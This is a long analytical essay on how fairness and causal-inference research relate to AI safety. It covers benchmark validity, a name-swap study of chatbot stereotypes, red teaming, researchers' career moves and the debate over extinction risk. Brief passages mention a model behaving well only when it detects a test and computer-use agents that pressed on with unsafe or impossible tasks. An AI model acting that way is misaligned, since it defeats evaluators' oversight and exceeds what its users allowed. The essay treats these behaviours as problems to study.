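Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a public collection of chats, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of queries and sexual content for 5.93%. By the formula, the model would comply with a harmful self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries, and with one for sexual content about once in 110. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its inputs. The refusal rates alone don't show such a large difference. But the calculation assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's, and it ignores severity, even though one answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds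 of explicit stories.

### Changing the user's name

Fairness researchers have long tested for discrimination by changing only a name. In a well-known 2004 experiment, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with similar CVs and distinctly Black-sounding names. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues brought this method into OpenAI's safety work in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024).

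Most fairness research is about people being judged, such as job applicants. But people use chatbots to write their own CVs more often than to screen other people's. Eloundou and colleagues therefore study "first-person fairness", meaning fairness towards the user. ChatGPT can store a user's name, which could influence its answers. At the time, it had access to the name in about 15% of chats.

The researchers took the first message from real chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. A second model, GPT-4o, then judged whether giving one answer in a pair to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to whom. The researchers did not tell it which name had produced which answer. In earlier trials, when the prompt included the names, it had labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype.

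Chatbots give varied answers even to the same person, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose that a woman gets the education answer with probability p and a man gets it with probability q. A pair fits the stereotype with probability p(1 − q) and reverses it with probability (1 − p)q. Eloundou and colleagues subtract one from the other, which in this example gives

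p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

If both probabilities are 0.5, a quarter of pairs will look sexist, but another quarter will reverse the stereotype, so the score is zero. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.2.

This is close to counterfactual fairness, but changing a name captures only one causal path. Men and women may also write differently or ask about different things, and the chatbot may respond to that. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't detect such effects, since the message stays the same when the name changes.

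They tested six OpenAI models on 66 tasks in nine domains, using names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The prompts came from 1.1 million real ChatGPT messages. They found no significant differences in the quality of answers. On a random sample of chats, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers for every model. Rates were higher for open-ended tasks. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on story writing, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task.

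They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On tasks chosen because they showed bias, the final models' rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower. Safety teams can use such results to see which stage of training introduces or reduces a problem.

The reliability of these numbers depends on the model that compared the pairs, so the researchers had people rate a sample of pairs from public chats. For gender, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating. For race, where each group's names were compared with white-sounding names, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and only 0.34 for Hispanic names. The finding that racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes is therefore less secure than the finding about gender. Ratings from Anthropic and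 Meta models did not match human ratings substantially better overall.

The study also covered only English text and mostly American names, and the 66 tasks accounted for about a third of prompts. Although it used real messages, it belongs to the capability layer because it examined what the chatbot wrote, not what happened to the people who read it. A rate of one in a thousand could be trivial or could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users.

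### Does a safety test measure safety?

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure. Weidinger and colleagues describe a benchmark for harmful stereotypes that counted associations between pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could get a worse score for making a harmless association.

The idea comes from psychology and educational testing, and fairness researchers applied it to algorithms before it became common in safety evaluation. Weidinger and colleagues cite 2021 work on measurement by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who later joined a large study of AI benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

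For that larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank models in a similar order, and that benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. Safety benchmarks often failed this test. Those labelled as measuring bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content frequently had correlations near or below zero with others under the same label. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

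The BBQ benchmark contains questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased, or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ scores are often the only bias results that companies publish with a new model, and they may improve as models get better at reasoning, without any change in how the models treat people.

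In another benchmark, a model uses details such as race, gender and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the benchmark scores the predictions by demographic parity. A model that has learned more about real inequality may predict a wider gap between groups and so appear less fair. That would explain why scores on this test were linked to general knowledge.

Weak agreement between bias benchmarks doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because bias may have several parts and two sound tests could measure different ones. Desai and colleagues compare this with the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. If bias does have several parts, a developer who reports one test has measured only one of them, and readers can't tell which.

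Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found a similar problem inside a single score. They examined whether HELM Safety, Stanford's public comparison of models, measures a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its datasets seemed relevant, but in three of them models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, so these datasets could hardly distinguish one model from another. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, was still hard enough to do so.

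HarmBench includes direct harmful requests, harmful requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each item is and how able each test-taker is. If a single tendency explained a model's score, one ability per model should be enough to predict which items it passed. Estimating three abilities per model, one for each kind of request, clearly improved predictions of results the researchers had held back.

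The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a text depends largely on whether the model memorised it. A model that refuses all 298 other requests but fails all 100 copyright items passes 298 of 398 items. A second model that passes every copyright item but complies with 100 harmful requests gets the same score, although the difference would matter to someone choosing a model for a school.

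The combined score can also distort comparisons between companies. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall ability, the two groups still performed differently on 13 items. Scoring the three kinds of request separately reduced this to one item. That doesn't show that the companies' models are equally safe, because the separate scores could already account for real differences between them. The comparison also included only 32 models, and other language models judged the answers.

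### Audits and red teams

Weidinger and colleagues describe safety audits that consider a company's governance and documentation as well as its system's test results. Such an audit might have caught the lapse in supervision at Uber.

If developers use a test to guide training, their models will improve on it whether or not they become safer. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommend that the people who evaluate a system for public assurance be separate from its developers and keep their tests secret from them. But outside evaluators often lack the data they need. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can fully repeat the study of first-person fairness, because the chats are private. OpenAI has published the instructions that tell its models a user's name, though, so other researchers can run similar tests on their own prompts.

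In red teaming, people try to make a system produce something harmful. What they find depends on what they know and can imagine, so a tester who has never heard a slur won't check whether the model uses it. Participatory red teaming addresses this by including people from the communities that a system may affect. Yu and colleagues recommend websites where outsiders can submit successful attacks and get credit when evaluators add them to a benchmark.

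Who judges the results also matters. Suppose nine of ten raters see nothing wrong with an image, while the tenth recognises an insult to their own community. A majority vote would label the image harmless. Weidinger and colleagues warn against combining ratings in ways that hide such disagreement, and suggest reporting who the raters were.

Participation takes people's time and can expose them to upsetting material, and some communities may not want researchers to study them at all. Participation is also more useful for some risks than others. People from many backgrounds will notice stereotypes that a small team would miss, but finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen mainly requires biologists.

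### Systemic effects before release

Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluators can gather useful evidence about a system's effect on society before society has used it, and that developers can release a system in stages. They accept a point that a developer might raise as an objection, that nobody can measure the effect directly until the system is in use.

Before a model's release, researchers can forecast its effects by studying similar technologies or comparing what the model can do with the tasks in people's jobs. These rough forecasts may show that a model can do half of an accountant's tasks, but not whether accountants will become more productive or lose their jobs.

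A limited release provides better evidence. A hospital could introduce a system on randomly chosen wards and compare patients' care there with care on the other wards. But small trials can mislead when an effect depends on how many people use the system. Job applicants with AI-written cover letters might do well in a trial because their rivals don't have them, and the advantage could disappear once everyone has them.

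This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it has become hard to change. Software eases the dilemma somewhat because developers can update it after release. The objection therefore shows that no single test can certify a system's effect on society in advance, but not that evaluating those effects is pointless. Developers can release a system in stages and decide beforehand what they will monitor and which results would make them stop. This works best for a system that runs on the developer's own servers, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

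## Who has moved into safety research from these fields, and how?

The founders of the main research group on causal models and AI safety were safety researchers who took up causality. Some causal inference researchers joined them later. Two people with a background in fairness or accountability later took senior safety jobs at OpenAI. Others have advised safety bodies or written papers with safety researchers while staying in their own field.

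### Safety researchers who took up causality

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members wrote many of the papers on influence diagrams and agents discussed above. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where Carey worked, dates the founding to late 2020, while Carey's CV lists 2021. Both founders had already worked on safety for years by then.

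Carey first studied medicine and bioinformatics. In 2016 and 2017 Carey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and interned at the Future of Humanity Institute. After interning at OpenAI in 2018, Carey returned to the Future of Humanity Institute and led its AI safety team from 2019 to 2022. Carey began a doctorate in statistics only in 2020, under Robin Evans, who works on causal inference. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for the doctorate.

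Carey's own accounts fit this order. In the acknowledgements to the doctoral thesis, Carey remembers talking with Everitt in 2019 about Pearl's causal models and how they might be used in AI safety. In a profile for Oxford's statistics department (*Ryan Carey*), Carey describes having long been interested in problems such as obedience and the manipulation of users, and increasingly recognising that causal models could help with them.

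Everitt also started in safety. Everitt (2022) describes his thesis at the Australian National University as the first to focus entirely on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed the field's problems and the solutions researchers had proposed. The first paper on agents' incentives and causal influence diagrams came out a year later. By 2022 Everitt was leading a small DeepMind team on causal approaches to AGI safety. In 2025 he still gave AGI safety as his subject and still led the working group (Everitt, 2025).

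Carey and Everitt are therefore good evidence that safety researchers found causal methods useful, but no evidence that causal inference researchers were drawn to safety.

At their 2023 tutorial, Carey and colleagues listed 13 members of the Causal Incentives Working Group. Five were at Oxford, two at Imperial College London, two at Google DeepMind, and one each at King's College London, University College London, New York University and the University of Barcelona. Most were university staff or students, and joining did not require a job at a safety organisation. These affiliations don't show what the members worked on before. The group recommends introductory reading on both causality and AGI safety, so it seems to expect newcomers who know only one of them.

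### Causal researchers who moved towards safety

Karthika Mohan moved from causal inference to a safety research centre before the working group existed. She took her doctorate under Judea Pearl at the University of California, Los Angeles. From 2017 to 2021 she was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell mentored her. She then became an assistant professor at Oregon State University. According to the center's *Our People*, her interests include causal inference, graphical models and AI safety, and she is on the editorial board of the *Journal of Causal Inference*.

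Jonathan Richens changed both employer and topic. After a doctorate in quantum information theory, he became a senior researcher at Babylon Health, a digital health company, where, according to Imperial College London's *Dr Jonathan Richens*, he applied machine learning and causal inference to problems in healthcare, medicine and algorithmic fairness. He and Everitt later proved that sufficiently robust agents must have learned a causal model. Richens now describes himself as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's alignment team.

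Richens's publications show that he came to work closely with the group. ML Anthology's *Richens, Jonathan* lists six papers from 2022 to 2025, four of them written with Everitt. The earliest, *Counterfactual Harm*, was written without Everitt, but the working group includes it among its papers. The paper argues that an agent needs a causal understanding of the world to avoid harm reliably when conditions change. Harm is a concern in medicine as well as AI safety, so the paper could belong to either part of his career.

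Alexis Bellot is harder to classify. He did his doctorate at Cambridge under Mihaela van der Schaar, spent a year at Columbia with Elias Bareinboim and joined DeepMind in May 2022. He describes the job in *Alexis Bellot CV* as research on "Causality, Safety, and Alignment of AI systems". But the CV, which runs to 2024, lists 31 papers, none with "safety" or "alignment" in the title. Most are about causal inference or predictions in healthcare. His shorter biography, *Alexis Bellot*, mentions causality and robust machine learning but not safety.

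In 2025 Bellot published *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with Richens and Everitt. Going by his job description, he moved into safety in 2022, but going by his paper titles, it was perhaps not until 2025. Titles are a crude guide, because a method for making reliable predictions in new environments can be useful for safety whatever its title. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat a new employer as proof that a researcher has changed subject.

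These three people also came to safety research by different routes. Mohan took a temporary research post at a university safety centre, Bellot went from a postdoctoral post to a company, and Richens had already worked in industry. None of them had to give up causal inference, and Richens's best-known work with Everitt is based on it.

### From fairness and accountability to OpenAI

Alex Beutel has moved furthest into managing safety research. At Google, Beutel co-led a team on responsible machine learning and contributed to more than 50 product launches. As of mid-2026, Beutel led safety research at OpenAI, including work on safety training, robustness, oversight, interpretability and the rules for how models should behave.

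Before working on fairness, from 2013 onwards, Beutel published papers on detecting fraud in social networks and recommending things to users. Of the five fairness papers on Beutel's personal page, four date from 2019 and 2020. The fifth is the study of names and stereotypes in ChatGPT, which Beutel co-wrote at OpenAI. The safety papers date from 2024 and 2025 and cover topics such as how to train a model to give some instructions priority over others, and how to use a model's reasoning to make it safer.

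Fairness research was one of several lines of work that led Beutel to a job in safety, and it continued after the move. Work on robustness may have been just as relevant. In 2020 Beutel co-wrote a paper on generating text that exposes weaknesses in language models, and in 2024 one on automated red teaming. Both involve searching systematically for inputs that make a model fail.

David Robinson came to OpenAI from research on the accountability of algorithms. Knight First Amendment Institute's *David G. Robinson* describes a scholar who co-founded Upturn, an organisation that works with civil rights groups on justice in digital technology. He wrote his first book, *Voices in the Code*, as a visiting scientist at Cornell, and later held posts at Berkeley and Apple University. The Org's *David Robinson*, a profile of the OpenAI employee, also lists Upturn, Cornell, Berkeley and Apple University,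 a close enough match to identify him despite his common name. It says he joined OpenAI in May 2023.

Robinson took a different kind of safety job from Beutel's. He led the team that explained to the public what OpenAI's models do, how they work and what risks they might pose. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) notes that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist.

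This work had a close precedent in fairness research. At the 2019 fairness conference, Margaret Mitchell, Deborah Raji, Timnit Gebru and six colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that describe a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Companies that must explain a model's risks to outsiders need people who can write such documents, and many of these writers will not be engineers.

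Robinson joined a safety team without first accepting the concern about catastrophic risk that many people regard as the core of the field. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo recounts that Robinson arrived in 2023 sceptical of both grand promises and predictions of doom. After three years inside the company, he could no longer be sure that the arguments about catastrophe were wrong.

Marshall finds Robinson a more reliable witness because Robinson did not come from Silicon Valley, but also suspects that anyone who works somewhere for three years will absorb some of its assumptions. Both could be true. Robinson saw evidence that outsiders don't have while working among colleagues who already had a view of what it meant.

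Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. A week later, he called the company's culture "broken", as Simon (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson wants governments to regulate advanced AI much as they regulate nuclear power and aviation.

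Robinson's complaint resembles Raji and Dobbe's account of the Uber crash, in which managers had a tool for checking on operators and rarely used it. Both criticisms concern how an organisation behaves, which no test of the model would reveal. His earlier work on accountability may have prepared him to look for such problems, but safety staff without that background have also resigned and criticised the same company, so we can't tell from his career whether it did.

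### Advisers and co-authors who stayed in their field

Deborah Raji has taken part in many of the main AI safety institutions while continuing to work on accountability. Raji was a delegate to the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. In 2024 Raji attended the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and spoke at a conference on companies' safety frameworks that Britain's AI Safety Institute organised. In 2025 Raji joined the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group of Canada's AI safety institute. Raji also co-wrote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence about AI risks produced with the British government, and California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy.

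Raji served on FAccT's steering committee from 2021 to 2025 and led a team at the Mozilla Foundation that studied tools for auditing AI. The main research themes on Raji's CV are audits, documentation, evaluation, research ethics and whether systems work in practice. They do not include misaligned goals or loss of human control. Raji gave a keynote called "Safety, By Any Other Name" at a 2024 workshop on AI safety.

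Raji has also contributed, but in a different way from Beutel. An adviser can influence which harms a safety institute studies without taking a job there or changing subject. But advisers do not decide what the institute does, and a CV does not show how much of their advice it followed. Similarly, Raji's name on a report with many authors shows that the organisers included someone from fairness research, but not how much Raji shaped its conclusions.

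Silvia Chiappa is another collaborator who kept working on an existing subject. Chiappa had worked with the statistician Philip Dawid at Cambridge and with Bernhard Schölkopf at the Max Planck Institute, both prominent in causal inference. Chiappa describes leading Google DeepMind's Causal Intelligence team and lists causality and fairness among several interests, but not safety (*Silvia Chiappa*). Chiappa co-wrote the paper on unfair predictions from fair labels with Carolyn Ashurst, Carey and Everitt, and also co-wrote five of the papers on Bellot's CV. Working for the same company may have made it easier for Chiappa and Everitt to collaborate.

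Ashurst was the first author of the paper on fair labels and is thanked as a collaborator in Carey's thesis. The working group counts the paper among its own. But neither Ashurst nor Chiappa was on the 2023 list of members, so counting everyone who had written a paper with the group would overstate how many had joined.

Bellot's two mentors made the same kind of contribution from universities. Van der Schaar co-wrote the paper that treats preference learning as a causal inference problem, and Bareinboim was among the researchers who independently proved that the graphical test for value of information is complete. Both results are useful to safety researchers, and producing them did not require joining a safety organisation.

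Conversely, people can hold a post at a safety centre without working on its central problems. Emma Pierson is on the faculty of the Center for Human-Compatible AI but describes her research areas as inequality and healthcare. George Obaido, a research fellow there, has collaborated with a network that studies how to improve access to opportunity for disadvantaged communities. The centre accommodates such work, so these affiliations aren't evidence that either researcher has started working on the control of advanced AI.

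### How common are such moves?

Careers like these show that people can move between the fields, and sometimes in what order they changed jobs and subjects. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the causal inference and fairness researchers who considered safety work and stayed where they were. People who moved are also easier to find. Someone who leads safety research at OpenAI has a public profile that mentions it, but a decision not to apply for a safety job doesn't appear on a CV.

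One way to reduce this bias is to look at everyone who left one research group, whatever they did next. *Our Group* lists seven alumni of Robin Evans's causal inference group, where Carey did a doctorate, and gives destinations for five. Two became postdoctoral researchers, at University College London and the University of Amsterdam. The others went to Graphcore, which makes AI chips, the consultancy Taylor Fry and the trading firm Optiver. None of the five is listed at a safety organisation.

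Jake Fawkes, the alumnus closest to fairness research, wrote a thesis on causal machine learning and algorithmic fairness. He then went to work with Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness. Lists of people who changed fields leave out ordinary academic careers like his. One of the group's eight current doctoral students, Ayub Kharel, names AI safety as a research interest.

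Five destinations are far too few to estimate a rate. Even if one in five graduates of such groups went to safety organisations, a list of five graduates would include no one who did about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The group is also not a random choice. Its students included a leading safety researcher, so its members probably had better connections to the field than most causal statisticians do.

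Carey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute but later left for finance and is now at Optiver. Robinson has also left his safety post. Finding out whether these fields are supplying safety research with a lasting workforce would require counting the people who leave as well as those who arrive.

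## Why have many fairness researchers declined to join?

Some fairness researchers who have publicly explained why they stay out of AI safety think that talk of catastrophe takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Others doubt that AI systems can do what safety researchers fear, distrust the movement that funded much of the field, or object to how the field defines safety. These may not be the most common reasons, because most of the published statements come from a few well-known people, and researchers who simply prefer their own subject have little reason to explain that publicly.

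### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four rejected the letter within days.

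Their statement, which Coldewey (2023) quotes at length in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, called hypothetical risks "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of AI. Those harms included the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products generate. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

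The argument depends on attention and money being scarce. A legislator who spends a year on a bill about runaway AI has less time for people wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

On the day the letter appeared, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had cut their responsible AI teams. A few months later, Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that companies were said to be investing heavily in AI safety while cutting teams that dealt with harms from current systems. These cuts suggest that companies weren't strongly committed to this work. They don't suggest that the money went to research on extinction, because technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people in all kinds of jobs since the previous year.

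*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

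They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. Executives were already powerful. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks.

The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators had already spent time debating and passing the bill. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might pay for cleaner training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. They say little about competition for research grants and university posts, which may matter most to a fairness researcher. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has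 an interest in the answer.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

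Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, the extinction headlines should have lowered the ratings for those harms. The estimated changes were as follows.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
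|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P value, adjusted here for the number of tests, is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only estimate that suggests distraction, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The third experiment's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true drop of more than 0.2 is unlikely. People in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential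 ones, whichever headlines they had read.

A post from the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That overstates the result, because a person can rate two risks highly, but a foundation can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against a simple distraction of individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* is concerned with effects beyond individuals, arguing that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about AI's effects on society.

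Headlines about extinction therefore probably don't make ordinary readers care less about bias. Researchers would need budgets and grant records to find out whether funders and governments behave differently. For instance, they could check whether foundations that began to fund work on catastrophic risk then gave less to fairness research than similar foundations did.

### Can AI systems do what safety researchers fear?

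In the same 2023 statement, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors objected to language that "inflates the capabilities of automated systems and anthropomorphizes them" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). They argued that such language leads people to trust chatbots too much and to hold the software responsible instead of the company that built it.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that AI products already in use often don't work, and that policymakers ask whether a system is ethical or aligned with human values without asking whether it does its job. If a government's software for detecting welfare fraud picks people almost at random, making it accuse men and women equally often wouldn't make it worth using.

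This is a strong argument about deployed products. It extends to loss of control only if systems that fail at ordinary jobs can't be capable enough to escape human control. That assumption was reasonable in 2022 but is much weaker now. By late 2026, leading models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone may still doubt that such systems will escape control, but not on the grounds that they can't do difficult intellectual work.

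Bender remains unconvinced by examples of this kind. In a series of posts, she calls it "wishcasting" when people cite scientific results from fields other than their own, which they usually know from media coverage, as achievements of "AI". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, and in the posts she recommends discussing each technology separately.

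That is good advice for anyone buying software, since a model's ability to prove theorems is no evidence that a hiring tool sold under the same name works. But it isn't an argument against worrying about loss of control. A computer can check a model's proofs line by line, however the model is marketed, and a list of separate technologies would still include the capable agents that safety researchers worry about.

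The part of the argument about models failing in use still holds. A model can be excellent at mathematics and useless in a hospital where the records are incomplete and nobody has time to check its answers. A capable system can also be unreliable. The computer-use agents that continued with unsafe or impossible tasks were both failing at their job and hard to control. Fairness and safety researchers could study that failure together without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

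### Does it matter who founded and funded the field?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, partly because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Many effective altruists think preventing human extinction deserves a large share of their effort, and some fund AI safety research.

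*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how AI safety became a career path. A computer science student joins a reading group, reads about superintelligence, follows online forums and takes a job building language models in the hope of making them safer. The paper treats forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions as parts of one community with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. In 2022 the community received a large amount of money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which closed after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

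Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideas as well as the money. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, Gebru's own institute, describes their 2024 paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to the page, they trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which sought to control who had children. They argue that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability.

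A method can be sound even if it has a disreputable history. Ronald Fisher, who developed the randomised experiment, supported eugenics, and fairness researchers rightly still run randomised experiments. A method's funding doesn't make it unsound either. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, paid for Carey's doctorate, but anyone can check the proofs about incentives without trusting Carey or the funder.

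The origins of research matter more when it depends on judgement. Suppose ten forecasters all put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Their agreement is informative if they reached that figure independently, but it may be little better than one person's opinion if they all learned to think about AI from the same few books and forums. Funders also decide which questions researchers can afford to study, and sound answers to those questions can still give a lopsided picture.

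Gebru and Torres's claim that discriminatory attitudes persist is different because it concerns people working today. A history of ideas can suggest where to look for such attitudes, but showing how common they are would take evidence about the people themselves. The claim also covers a very mixed group, since some of the people most worried about extinction want to stop AGI while others are building it. They don't all need longtermism to justify their fears, because a disaster that killed everyone alive would be terrible even if we gave no weight to future generations.

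Fairness research also has awkward funders. Gebru and Mitchell both worked at Google, and Google's DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute both sponsored the first AIES conference. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave it about €3.5 million. A researcher may reasonably refuse a job or grant from either source, but the funding is not a reason to reject a result.

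Gebru and Torres's practical advice is less divisive than their historical account. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of attempting AGI. Many signers of the pause letter would probably agree with at least some of this advice.

### Who decides what counts as safety?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argue that the technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate, though they don't dismiss the dangers of advanced AI. They say that "only a sociotechnical approach" can limit current and future dangers. Their title asks on whose terms people define safety, which is a fair question when the engineers who build a system also decide which of its failures count. In its report on a workshop that Lazar co-organised, Stanford Ethics in Society calls community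 advocacy groups a notable omission from much safety work.

The Uber crash supports Lazar and Nelson's case, since better software alone would not have made the managers check on their drivers. But some problems remain technical under any definition. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, asking the people it affects what they value won't reveal that, so someone has to design a better test. A sociotechnical approach can include this work, so their argument is better understood as a reason to change safety research than to stay out of it.

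*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes changing the definition of AI safety to include any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, such as work on bias, misinformation and privacy. By this definition, fairness researchers have always worked on AI safety, so there is no separate field for them to join.

Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, called this kind of broadening of "AI safety" a "purposeful confusion of terms" in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. He contrasted the survival of civilisation with the number of women in headscarves in AI-generated pictures of mechanics. His example was trivial, and wrongful arrests would have been harder to mock. A broad term also doesn't make everything under it equally serious, just as doctors prioritise cancer over acne even though medicine covers both.

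Other critics don't want to use the word "safety". In November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, was still wary of building policy around "safe AI". One good reason to be wary is that a system with no technical fault, such as a camera that correctly identifies every protester, can be safe in an engineer's sense and still be unjust.

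Some people in AI safety have a tactical reason to define the field narrowly. *Alignment and safety, part one* argues that early work on racial and gender bias made it easier for the Trump administration and technology interests to dismiss "AI safety" as political, and that this led to some rebranding as "AI security". When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fairness researchers who had been told that safety included everyone could see that this might quickly change.

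Bender disputes the story of a split, arguing that AI ethics and AI safety were never one field. Institutional history mostly supports her, since the two fields grew up around separate meetings and organisations. However, Public Seminar (2024) traces AI ethics partly to earlier philosophers who asked whether computers could make ethical decisions, and mentions a related tradition of software ethics concerned with "safety critical" systems. Those subjects are now closer to AI safety than to most fairness research. But this shared history doesn't oblige today's researchers to bring the fields together, and calling the situation a split can make it seem that fairness researchers left a field they never belonged to.

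### Why safety researchers have not recruited more of them

Some safety researchers are reluctant too, complaining that proposals from AI ethics are too hard to formalise. Engineers can train a system to maximise a number, but it is hard to express an instruction like "be just" in those terms.

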